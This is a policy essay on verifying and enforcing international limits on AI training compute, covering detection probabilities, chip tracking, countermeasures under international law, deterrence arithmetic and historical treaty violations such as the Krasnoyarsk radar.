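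Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) stresses that Myanmar never had to prove its innocence. B would not have to either, and its refusal to open a building would help A only if other evidence already suggested a breach there. The judges also treated a UN fact-finding mission's reports as generally reliable because its methods were sound and it had corroborated its findings, even though it had used a lower standard of proof than the court. A report by independent inspectors would probably help A more than its own satellite photographs.

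### What an alarm is worth

Long before any trial, A has to decide how far to trust its own evidence. Suppose A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B is cheating. Its monitoring system raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where there is a violation, and in 10 per cent of cases where there is none. If the alarm goes off, the chance that B is cheating rises to about 30 per cent, though many people would put it at around 80 per cent.

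In 1,000 such situations, B would be cheating in 50 and complying in 950. The system would catch 40 of the 50 violations but would also raise 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be genuine.

If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of a violation rises to about 77 per cent. The second system would flag 32 of the 40 genuine cases but only nine or ten of the 95 false ones. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by eight, because an alarm is eight times as likely when there is a violation as when there is none. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 8 to 19 after the first alarm, and reach 64 to 19 after the second.

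The answer also depends heavily on what A believed at the start:

| Starting belief that B is cheating | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 84% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 96% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 99% |

After one alarm, a government that trusted B would still think B was very probably innocent, while one that distrusted B would think it was probably guilty. Both could be reasoning correctly from the same evidence. A would therefore need more evidence to convince B's friends than to convince itself.

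If A accused B outright when the probability of a breach was 30 per cent, it would be wrong more than twice as often as right. A probability of 77 per cent would meet the test Carlson proposes for nuclear inspectors, that a violation be more likely than not, but A would still be wrong nearly one time in four. No court has put a number on "fully conclusive", though 77 per cent is surely too low.

A has options between doing nothing and punishing B. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists steps that a government could take on ambiguous evidence, in rising order of severity: ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, demand more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows, or ask B to switch off some of its clusters during the investigation. The paper also mentions partial penalties, meant to keep a state from committing one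 large violation through many small ambiguous ones. But a partial penalty still wrongs an innocent state unless the agreement allows it or A was free to impose it anyway.

Which step makes sense depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If failing to pause a real violation would be four times as bad as pausing an innocent data centre, a pause is worth demanding once the chance of a violation passes 20 per cent, so a single alarm is enough. If wrongly imposing sanctions would be four times as bad as wrongly withholding them, A should wait until the chance passes 80 per cent, and two alarms fall just short. The ratios are invented, but they show why A can reasonably demand a pause on evidence that would not justify a sanction.

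All this assumes that the alarms are independent. If two analysts study the same satellite image, the second adds little. An electricity record and an employee's report together give much better evidence, because a mistake in one is unlikely to cause a mistake in the other. If the second system instead finds nothing, the chance that B is cheating falls from 30 per cent to about 9 per cent.

The 5 per cent also refers to B as a whole, and the figure for any particular building is far lower. If A scanned 10,000 industrial buildings, one of which held the hidden cluster, the first alarm would go off at about a thousand innocent ones. Even a building that set off four independent alarms would have only a 29 per cent chance of holding the cluster. A therefore needs information about where to look.

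### What monitoring can establish

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance on its own. The hardware layers can probably be circumvented until engineers have done much more work on them, but governments could use the human layers with fairly little preparation.

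Baker and colleagues reason that a system is about as good as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared data centres but only 40 per cent at undeclared ones, a careful government should assume that they would catch 40 per cent overall. The study covers only the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. B's use of a thousand chips for 23 days is well below that scale.

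Tracking chips from the factory is the most promising way to prevent new hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible because so few companies can make the chips. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print them. If every new chip went into a register, inspectors would only have to find the chips made before the agreement began.

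There are already many of those. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, a thousand times as many as B's company used. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to know where it is. Epoch AI's survey of data centres located facilities housing about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

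Satellites and other national technical means work best on large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide it. Smaller data centres increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings, so they are much harder to detect. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed every site below. B's cluster draws between one and two megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the two researchers also think that if a state deliberately hides its sites, outsiders cannot rule out the existence of one with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

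On-site checks are much stronger, but only once A knows which site to check. Inspectors in the right building can count the chips and compare them with the register. Working out what the chips computed is harder. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules about data-centre computations, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They also think a state can learn only a limited amount about these computations without its rival's cooperation. Their view is more cautious than the United Nations brief, which described the use of computing power as verifiable now or in the near future.

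The remaining source of evidence is the people who work there. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but say their success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows about the run independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, somebody will almost certainly report a run involving 200 people, but the chance falls to about one in three with 20. A smaller run probably needs fewer people, so whistleblowing, like the other methods, becomes less effective as runs shrink.

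Drafters therefore have to choose between a low limit and one whose breach can be proved. Another draft agreement sets the ceiling at 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that in 23 days takes 10,000 H100s instead of a thousand, and satellites can mostly find clusters of about that size. Two other proposals would set the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would need more than six years to reach. A ceiling that high would be much easier to police, but it would also permit far more powerful models.

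The choice gets worse with time, because the limit has to fall as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a limit that takes 10,000 chips to break would have to fall in about two years to one that roughly 1,000 chips could break.

### What proof costs

Demanding better evidence can also make an agreement harder to reach. In early 1963, as War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors sent to find out could also spy. The negotiators never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

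The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare partly because monitoring can endanger the side being monitored. Each side needs to see enough of the other's activity to judge whether the other is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the monitoring side could exploit in a later crisis or war. Sometimes any access that would reassure one side would be unsafe for the other.

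Inspecting an AI data centre can expose legitimate secrets because permitted and forbidden work can run on the same machines. An inspector checking the size of a training run might ask how many chips B has, how they are connected and what they were doing. The answers could also show how quickly B can expand its computing power and which sites do military work. War on the Rocks adds that a rival could store the data and learn more from it later with better AI. B may therefore have good reasons to refuse an inspection even if it is innocent, so a refusal is weaker evidence of a breach than it looks.

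Baker and colleagues would deal with this by having a mutually trusted computer run the test and release only a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant". The verdict is a single bit, while the weights of a model like DeepSeek-R1 take up hundreds of gigabytes. A War on the Rocks article also calls for systems that separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, but describes their effectiveness against a determined state as unproven.

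Showing its evidence can expose A's own secrets. A very sharp photograph would show B how good A's satellites are, and an internal email would show that somebody inside the company is passing documents. B can then close the leak, and A may fail to detect the next training run. A could limit the damage by telling inspectors where to look without explaining how it knows, then using their findings as evidence instead of its own intelligence. But inspectors will want some reason to go there, because otherwise any government could send them wherever it liked.

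### An empty tunnel and missing weapons

The United States faced this kind of problem with North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had found a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri and suspected it was meant for a secret nuclear plant. The agreement gave Washington no clear right to visit, and North Korea at first asked for $300 million to allow it. The two governments reached a deal in March 1999. Washington denied paying for the visit, but it promised help with a potato-growing project and provided food aid.

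An American team inspected the site that May and found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, and did not violate the agreement, though nobody established what the site was for.

The inspection probably prevented a serious mistake, since some members of Congress already wanted to abandon the deal. But it came nine months after the newspaper report. That delay was tolerable because a reactor is hard to remove without leaving traces, but a company can copy an AI model elsewhere in hours. A clean result at one site is also weak evidence about the rest of the country. American officials later accused North Korea of pursuing uranium enrichment elsewhere.

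The United States and its allies decided not to wait for the inspectors already at work in Iraq. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes in the early 1990s, so governments already thought it likely that it was cheating again. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, showed the Security Council satellite photographs and played intercepted conversations. He cited four sources for his claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, but the claim rested mostly on one, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. An American agency had already labelled another of the four a fabricator.

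On 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical and biological weapons, said they needed months to finish. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

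Iraq had nevertheless broken its procedural duties. The Security Council had found it in material breach in November 2002, through resolution 1441, citing its failure to cooperate with inspectors. The next month, Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages that left important questions open, and it could not document the destruction of all its anthrax. Many governments took the gaps in the records as a sign of hidden weapons. The investigators later thought Saddam Hussein had deliberately kept up some of the doubt because he wanted Iran to fear him.

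### Duties that are easier to prove

Iraq's example makes the most common drafting solution look both useful and dangerous. That solution is to give B procedural duties whose breach A can prove without knowing what happened inside the building. If B must declare every large cluster, A can prove a breach by showing that a thousand chips are in a building that is not on the register, without reconstructing the training run. A serial number might be enough if the chip register places the chip in a declared data centre and inspectors find it somewhere else.

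Refusing to admit inspectors is even easier to prove, because it happens in front of witnesses. If the agreement gives B 24 hours to open the site and the gate is still shut after that, nobody can seriously dispute that B missed the deadline. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal as a sign of a hidden violation or define it as a violation in its own right.

Refusing entry can count as evidence of cheating or as a breach in itself. Suppose that a state with something to hide would refuse entry 60 per cent of the time, and an innocent state protecting its secrets 10 per cent of the time. If A puts the chance that B is cheating at 30 per cent after one alarm, a refusal would raise that to about 72 per cent. This estimate is still open to argument and depends on guesses about how innocent governments behave. But if refusal is itself a breach, it gives A near-certain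 proof of one. This is stronger than the "unable to verify" finding in nuclear safeguards, which records a doubt but does not by itself establish a violation.

One objection to such rules is that they punish paperwork errors. Companies miscount, sell equipment without updating the register, and underestimate how much computation a run will need. If a register of 20 million chips were wrong about one in a thousand, it would contain 20,000 mistakes, and a hostile government could use any of them as a grievance. If the agreement let that government respond to every missing form as severely as to a secret superintelligence project, most countries would sensibly refuse to join.

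Drafters can answer much of this by allowing for error. Nuclear inspectors already do, because no plant that handles plutonium in bulk can account for all of it exactly. They compare the discrepancy between the plant's records and its measured stock with the likely measurement error and with the amount needed for a bomb, which the IAEA takes to be 8 kilograms. For AI, the equivalent of that amount is the number of chips needed to break the limit. About 63 H100s running at half speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a discrepancy of five chips could wait for the next routine report, but one of a thousand could not. The 20,000 mistakes would matter little if they were scattered across many sites, but a great deal if most of them pointed to the same missing shipment.

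An honest mistake is also easy to correct. A company that forgot to register a cluster can register it the next day and let inspectors in. The agreement could excuse errors that a party reports on its own initiative or corrects within, say, ten days of a query, and count repeated errors at the same site more heavily. This excuse would not cover keeping inspectors out after a proper request, because that is not a paperwork error.

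That does not fully answer the objection. Iraq's record-keeping failures were real, but they were poor evidence that it still had the weapons. An agreement should therefore let A treat an undeclared cluster or a refused inspection as a proven breach without presuming that B also exceeded the training limit. For the same reason, the presumption in the draft by Scher and colleagues should apply only after someone has shown that a training run exceeded the limits.

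Refusals will be hardest to interpret at military and intelligence sites, where even an innocent B has a lot to lose by letting inspectors in. B could offer a narrower check there, such as a chip count by inspectors from a third country or a test that reports only whether the cluster complied. If B rejected every alternative, A would still not know what the cluster had done, but A could prove that B had broken its duty to let someone check.

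## How large a response may be when no loss is measured

A can now prove that B kept an undeclared cluster, and perhaps that B exceeded the training limit, but it still cannot show a loss. It must decide how strongly to respond. Under the WTO's equivalence rule, A probably could not retaliate at all. General international law allows A to respond, but under conditions that a government in a hurry could easily overlook.

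Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's 2001 text set out the conditions, which apply to countermeasures but not to retorsion.

### Pressure without punishment

Under Article 49, A may use countermeasures only to make B meet the duties that follow from its breach, which are to stop any continuing violation and repair what it has done. A may not use them to punish B. A may still use them months after the run finished, because the International Law Commission reasons that a state could otherwise escape countermeasures by completing the wrongful act. A can therefore keep its countermeasures in place until B has deleted the model and handed over a proper declaration.

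A has a weaker case for countermeasures if B gives up the model and opens the site but refuses to apologise. The International Law Commission thinks it highly unlikely that a state which has stopped its violation and offered compensation could properly face countermeasures just for withholding satisfaction, such as an apology. B has no compensation to offer because A has no loss, but the same reasoning probably protects B.

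A countermeasure must also be temporary, so A must end the suspension of its duty as soon as B has complied. A should choose a measure it can undo, if an effective one is available. The International Law Commission observes that notice of an activity is worthless once the activity has taken place, an example that fits AI agreements closely. If A stopped announcing its own training runs, B would never recover the warning it had missed. The measure would not automatically be unlawful, because the duty to choose a reversible measure applies only "as far as possible". But A would take less legal risk by withholding a delivery of chips, which it could ship later.

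As a countermeasure, A may set aside only duties that it owes to B. In an agreement with a hundred parties, A therefore cannot use the most obvious countermeasure, training its own model at four times the limit, because it also owes compliance to 98 other states that have done nothing wrong. It would have to suspend the treaty for material breach instead. If A withholds chips from B and a supplier in a third country loses business, that country can complain only if A has also broken a duty to it.

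### What A must do first

Before taking a countermeasure, A must call on B to comply, then notify B of its decision to act and offer to negotiate. These steps need not take more than a day. Article 52 makes an exception for urgent measures that preserve A's rights, such as a temporary freeze on assets that B could otherwise move out within hours. As worded, the exception removes the duty to give notice and offer to negotiate, but A must still make the initial demand. Because the demand reveals to B what A knows, A would be wise to deliver it and stop the chip shipment in the same hour.

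State A must suspend its countermeasures if the violation has ceased and the case is pending before a court or tribunal that can bind both states, provided State B cooperates with the procedure in good faith. The Security Council does not count because it is a political body, and the two-member Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues is probably too political as well. This rule would therefore seldom apply between the United States and China unless they had agreed to use such a court or tribunal.

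Article 50 forbids some responses altogether. A may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights, or break any other peremptory norm. It must still follow any dispute procedure that applies and respect B's embassies and diplomats. A could expel B's ambassador, which diplomatic law allows anyway, but could not search the embassy for records of the hidden site.

According to the International Law Commission, a state that wrongly accuses another and acts on the accusation is responsible for what it does, even if the mistake was honest. The Commission rejects the reading that such a state is protected by a tribunal's remark that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation". Suppose A withholds promised chips from B for six months because it suspects B's secret cluster breaks the agreement, and the cluster turns out to have been forecasting the weather. A then owes B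 reparation, and B can show a financial loss, although A could never show one from the suspected violation.

### How tribunals have weighed a response

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. Other articles let parties to an interdependent obligation take countermeasures without quantifiable damage. B will argue that the injury is zero, so no response is permitted, but this is hard to reconcile with that right, which would then be worthless. The International Law Commission also says that proportionality depends on the seriousness of the breach and the importance of the interest that the rule protects, as well as on the amount of injury.

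The leading example is a 1978 dispute between France and the United States over changing planes. The two countries had agreed that American airlines could fly from the West Coast to Paris via London. Pan Am wanted to move its Paris passengers to a smaller aircraft in London, and the French authorities refused to approve this. When Pan Am landed in France anyway, the gendarmerie intervened. The United States then ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles, a rather greater economic harm than Pan Am had suffered.

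The arbitrators in *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement* (Riphagen, Ehrlich and Reuter, 1978) nevertheless upheld the American response. They considered both the airlines' losses and the principle at stake, which was whether a government could forbid such changes of aircraft in third countries. That principle mattered to the United States well beyond its dealings with France, because it had air agreements with many other states. When the arbitrators took this into account, the American measures did not appear clearly disproportionate.

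A can make a similar argument. Whatever this model does, B's conduct raises the question of whether any party may train in secret, and the whole agreement depends on the answer. But the award gives this argument only limited support. Pan Am had lost a planned service, so the tribunal never had to decide how large a response may be when there is no loss. It also acknowledged that neither side had given it enough evidence to settle whether the response was proportionate, and it made only a very approximate judgement. Paul Reuter, one of the three arbitrators, accepted that questions of principle count but wanted to weigh them by their probable effects, and he had serious doubts about the size of the American response. On his approach, A would have to explain what would probably follow if secret runs became normal. This is a fair requirement, and A can meet it without claiming any loss.

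The tribunal also worried about escalation. It called a countermeasure "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party" and urged great moderation. It still allowed countermeasures during negotiations, especially when the state taking them offers a way to settle the dispute faster, as the United States had. A could make a similar offer by promising to drop its measures if inspectors found no violation at the site.

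Considering more than financial loss can also count against the responding state. When Hungary abandoned its share of the Danube dams, Czechoslovakia faced considerable losses if its own nearly finished works stood idle. It responded by diverting 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water for its own use before returning it to the main bed. The International Court of Justice held this disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of a fair share of a river that belonged to both. The court did not weigh one side's financial losses against the other's. Hungary's earlier agreement to a diversion did not help Czechoslovakia, because Hungary had agreed to one that the two governments would run together.

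The same objection could arise if the agreement gave both governments keys to each other's chips. If A found a way to use its key outside the agreed rules and shut down every data centre in B over one hidden run, B could argue, much as Hungary did, that it had consented only to joint control under those rules. However, the Court treated the construction work as lawful until Czechoslovakia dammed the river, so A can prepare by drafting its orders and warning its customs officers without breaking any promise.

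Only rough judgements are possible. If B merely failed to declare a run that was within the limit, A might shut B's inspectors out of one comparable site until the declaration arrived. If B's government ordered a run at four times the limit and hid it, A could reasonably withhold all the chips it had promised until B deleted the model and opened the site. Freezing all of B's central bank reserves over a single run would be much harder to defend. A is also safer if it suspends duties closely related to the ones B broke. The International Law Commission does not require this, but it thinks such measures are more likely to pass the test, so A should consider suspending duties under the AI agreement before those under a fisheries treaty.

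A's response must be proportionate even if only a disproportionate one would make B comply.

### States that are not injured

In an agreement with many parties, a state may have standing to complain only because the parties share an interest in compliance. In 2001, the International Law Commission did not settle whether such a state may also take countermeasures, because the question was too controversial. It found the practice sparse and saw no clearly recognised right. Article 54 therefore preserves the right to take "lawful measures" and leaves open what those are.

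Governments had sometimes acted as if they had the right. During the Kosovo crisis in 1998, Britain first planned to give Yugoslavia the twelve months' notice that their aviation agreement required before stopping its flights. It then banned them at once, arguing that President Milošević's government had forfeited the right to insist on notice because of his human rights record. Others gave a different justification. The Netherlands suspended treaty aid to Suriname in 1982 after a crackdown on the opposition, saying that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

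In the largest example, the European Union immobilised the Russian government's assets on its territory after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although Russia had not attacked any EU member. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) reports that Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions, has about €204 billion of these assets, and that the EU agreed in December 2025 to keep them immobilised indefinitely. Mediafax's *Rusia amenință UE cu acțiuni în instanță* reports that they are to stay frozen until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine. That condition resembles the one for ending a countermeasure, which lasts until the wrongdoer complies.

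If state immunity protects the assets, the EU's members need a legal excuse for freezing them. Many lawyers think customary law now provides one, because the ban on aggression is a duty owed to every state. Others doubt that state practice is extensive enough to establish such a right, and fear that powerful states would abuse it.

Spending Russia's money is harder to justify than freezing it. In a 2023 report for the Renew Democracy Initiative, an American advocacy group, Laurence Tribe and his co-authors argued that the countermeasure was the suspension of Russia's immunity, which was reversible because the EU could restore the immunity even after the money had gone. Oona Hathaway, Maggie Mills and Thomas Poston favour letting third states use countermeasures to secure reparations, but rejected this argument as too clever. Nobody can reverse the transfer itself, and once the money has gone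 it no longer gives Russia a reason to comply.

So far the EU has used only the earnings. Euroclear has passed on €8 billion of them since July 2024 to support Ukraine. Belgium objected to the legal and financial risks of a plan to use the assets themselves, and the plan failed in December 2025. In November 2026 Euroclear still considered the latest proposals unviable (Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026)). Even maintaining the freeze is expensive. By Euroclear's October report, sanctions and Russian retaliation had caused it €233 million in direct costs in 2026, mostly provisions for claims in Russian courts.

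This practice would help A only a little. Russia invaded openly, Ukraine is an identifiable victim that wants other states to act, and aggression breaks one of the most basic rules of international law. B's run was secret, has no known victim, and broke a limit that binds only the parties to one treaty. A court could accept everything the EU has done and still refuse to let uninjured states take countermeasures over a breach of a limit on computation.

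Drafters can avoid this dispute by making the limits interdependent obligations. A breach would then make every other party an injured state, able to act under Article 49 without relying on Article 54. The general test for such obligations is narrow, so the treaty should state expressly that each party observes the limits on condition that the others do. It should also list the breaches that injure every other party, such as exceeding the upper limit, keeping an undeclared cluster and refusing an inspection. States are free to agree on special rules for the consequences of a breach, and a clause like this ought to bind the states that accept it.

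The clause creates a new problem because it lets 99 governments respond to B separately. If each froze $10 million of B's assets, the total would be $990 million, in response to a run that cost about $4.4 million. Article 51 requires each countermeasure to be proportionate to the breach but sets no combined limit. The treaty could set one, or it could require the parties to agree on a single set of measures before any of them acted.

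### A penalty large enough to deter

A lawful response to B may still be too weak to discourage the next violator. Suppose a secret run is worth 100 units to B, and A has a 40 per cent chance of catching it. If B keeps the model even when caught, the penalty has to exceed 250 units (100 divided by 0.4) to deter the run. If B loses the model when caught, it gains 100 only in the 60 per cent of cases that A misses, or 60 on average, so a penalty above 150 (60 divided by 0.4) is enough.

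The lower figure assumes that A can remove B's whole gain, but deleting the model may not do that. If B kept half the value after A caught it, the penalty would have to exceed 200.

If A has no measured loss, a penalty equal to that loss is zero. A higher chance of detection does not raise the expected penalty, so B would gain from cheating even if it knew that A would catch it, provided B could keep the model.

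Countermeasures do better than that but still fall short, because A has to end them once B complies. If B gives up the model promptly, it loses its gain of 100 and suffers whatever harm the pressure did in the meantime, which may be very little. Before the run, B would still have expected to come out almost 60 ahead. Most of the missing 150 has to come from a penalty that B accepted when it signed or from unfriendly acts that A is allowed to take anyway.

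A very large penalty can also deter honest states from joining. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the other parties punish a state that has kept every promise. With a penalty of 250, an honest state would lose 12.5 on average. If the agreement is worth only 10 to that state after the costs of compliance, it will stay out.

The same 5 per cent also weakens deterrence, because an honest state may be punished too. At a penalty of 250, a state that cheats and keeps its gain breaks even on average, while an honest state loses 12.5. Honesty becomes the better choice only if the penalty exceeds about 286, which is the gain of 100 divided by the difference between the cheat's 40 per cent risk of punishment and the honest state's 5 per cent.

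| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of a false accusation | Does the cheat keep its gain? | Penalty must exceed | Average cost to an honest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | Yes | 286 | 14.3 |
| 40% | 5% | No | 171 | 8.6 |
| 40% | 1% | Yes | 256 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 5% | Yes | 133 | 6.7 |

A state that values the agreement at 10 would refuse to join on the terms in the first row and accept any of the others. Taking away the gain, avoiding false accusations and catching more cheats all make the agreement easier to join, but a heavier penalty on its own makes it harder.

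A 2026 model of AI developers' incentives, which also separates the decision to join from the decision to obey, gives a more hopeful result. It calculates the gain from cheating as the compliance costs avoided minus the cost of hiding. In its main example, the authorities punish half of all cheats and 6 per cent of honest members. On the model's own scale, the penalty has to be above 1.02 to deter cheating and below 4.67 to keep honest members in, so a wide range of penalties would work. In the first row of the table, no penalty would work, because it would have to be above 286 and below 200.

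The two examples differ mainly in how much an honest member gains from the agreement. In the model, honest membership is worth about 62 per cent of the gain from cheating, compared with 10 per cent for the reluctant state above. With error rates like these, a workable penalty exists only if honest membership is worth at least about a seventh of the gain from cheating.

In the model, membership also becomes more valuable as the agreement covers more of the world's frontier AI capacity. If coverage falls from 60 to 30 per cent, membership leaves honest members worse off. One of the two leading AI powers could cause a drop of that size by staying out. All these figures are illustrative, and the model describes a company making a single decision, so they can help identify which changes matter but cannot be used to set a real penalty.

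### Where the arithmetic fails between great powers

The calculation assumes that the penalty follows automatically once A has proved the breach. A regulator can more or less guarantee this for a company, but nobody can guarantee it for the United States or China. A would have to impose the penalty itself, probably at some cost to its own firms, and B could retaliate. If B thinks A would impose it only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 500 instead of 250.

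It also assumes that B's gain is modest. If B's leaders believed that one secret run could give them lasting dominance, they might value it at 10,000, and the penalty would have to exceed 25,000. A probably could not inflict that by peaceful means, and trying to would be disproportionate. If the run succeeded, B might also become too strong to punish. If B's leaders instead fear losing control of what they build, the run is worth less to them and a smaller penalty would be enough.

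The chance of detection will not stay at 40 per cent either. A heavier penalty gives B more reason to hide well and judges more reason to insist on strong proof. But A benefits if B has to repeat the violation. If B needs three secret runs and A has an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing each, A has a 78 per cent chance of noticing at least one.

The assumption that rivalry weakens most is that false accusations are accidents, because A might accuse B deliberately to hold back a competitor. If B put the chance of this at 20 per cent, it would expect to lose 50 on average from a penalty of 250, even if it never cheated. B would therefore want independent inspectors to confirm any breach before the penalty applied, and an honest A should want the same protection.

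### What A can do, by legal basis

| Response | Legal basis | What A must be able to prove | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel talks or expel diplomats | Retorsion | Nothing | None on size |
| End voluntary sharing of safety research | Retorsion | Nothing | A must not have promised to share it |
| Restrict chip exports to B | Retorsion, if no treaty forbids it | Nothing | Trade agreements may forbid it |
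| Withhold promised chips or shut out B's inspectors | Countermeasure | B's breach | Prior demand, proportion, must end when B complies |
| Freeze assets that immunity protects | Countermeasure | B's breach | The same |
| Suspend the agreement | Law of treaties | A material breach | Notice, and the loss of inspections |
| Make B forfeit chips | A clause in the agreement | Whatever the clause requires | The terms of the clause |

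Retorsion is useful to a government with no loss to show because the International Law Commission leaves such acts outside its articles, whatever the motive. A does not have to prove a breach, keep its response in proportion or stop when B complies. A can therefore use retorsion to supply part of the deterrent that countermeasures cannot. Suppose countermeasures make B give up the model, a forfeiture clause costs it another 60, and several years of tighter limits on chip exports cost it 120. The forfeiture and export limits total 180, more than the 171 in the second row of the earlier table, so they would deter B as long as it expects A to follow through.

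But a successful agreement leaves A with fewer acts of this kind. If A promised B a steady supply of chips to persuade it to sign, cutting it off is no longer retorsion, so A must prove a breach and respect every limit on countermeasures. The same applies to safety research once A has a duty to share it. Drafters could keep such benefits voluntary, though B might then value them little. They could also write that B loses the benefits for a fixed period after a confirmed breach, so that A can withdraw them without breaking a promise.

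Export limits are also ineffective as a response if A has already imposed them for other reasons. A would first have to relax them, as with snapback, and accept that B would be better equipped if the agreement later failed.

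## What happened when earlier treaties were broken in secret

Governments that caught a treaty partner cheating had most of these responses available but usually took years to choose one. The American strategist Fred Iklé had expected this. He was the first to set out the problem, in *After Detection – What?* (1961), which followed his RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). The debate at the time was about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé pointed out that detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, 2001).

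Iklé distinguished restoring the military balance from punishing the violator. If country B cheats and country A only rearms to where it would have been without the agreement, B has risked very little. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter B, A must be ready to go further by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race, which also hurts A. Iklé doubted that governments would do this, because they often have other plans they don't want to endanger over a past violation, and because people around the world soon forget it.

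Five later cases allow a rough test of his pessimism, and of the five views about what A may do.

### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. Large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, can warn of an attack but can also guide interceptors. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along each country's borders, facing outward.

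In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. It had been under construction for several years. The site was more than 465 miles from the nearest border, and the radar faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. Moscow could not hide a building that large, so it lied about its purpose, saying the radar would track objects in space. In an internal note of December 1986, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev (1986) conceded that the radar contradicted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

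The Soviet Union seems to have chosen the unlawful site for its Krasnoyarsk radar for practical reasons. According to Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), which draws on an account by two former Soviet experts, the defence ministry chose a cheaper site inland because the lawful one near Norilsk had harsh weather and no infrastructure. If the United States had needed to prove harm, or even a hostile plan, it would probably have failed.

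It did not try to prove either. In September 1988 the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that such radars take years to build, so a ban on inland ones gave each side time to see a forbidden defence coming. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he called the rule a sort of insurance policy. The two men also discussed smaller radar parts the Soviets had moved to Gomel, in what is now Belarus. Colin Powell, then national security adviser, said the issue was the parts' location, not their purpose. Washington had treated Gomel as a minor matter and raised it privately, and became more worried only when assembly work resumed.

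For more than five years, the Americans had pressed without success for the larger radar's removal, partly through the treaty's joint commission. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) then warned that while the radar stood, there would be no treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons (START), and Washington might declare a material breach. It added that halting construction would not be enough.

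The Soviet Union had already halted construction of the radar in October 1987. It offered to dismantle the radar if both sides promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for an agreed period, and then proposed turning the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Dismantling began only in May 1990, almost seven years after the satellite pictures. The Soviets had never finished the radar or switched it on.

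Refusing to sign a new treaty is retorsion, so the United States did not have to keep its response proportionate. The refusal worked largely because Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted START. The long delay did little damage because the radar was unfinished and could not guide interceptors.

Shevardnadze implied that the military had misled the civilian leadership. But at least some civilians knew, because Katayev worked for the Communist Party's central apparatus and his note predates the admission by almost three years. A should therefore be cautious if B's government says that its own officials deceived it.

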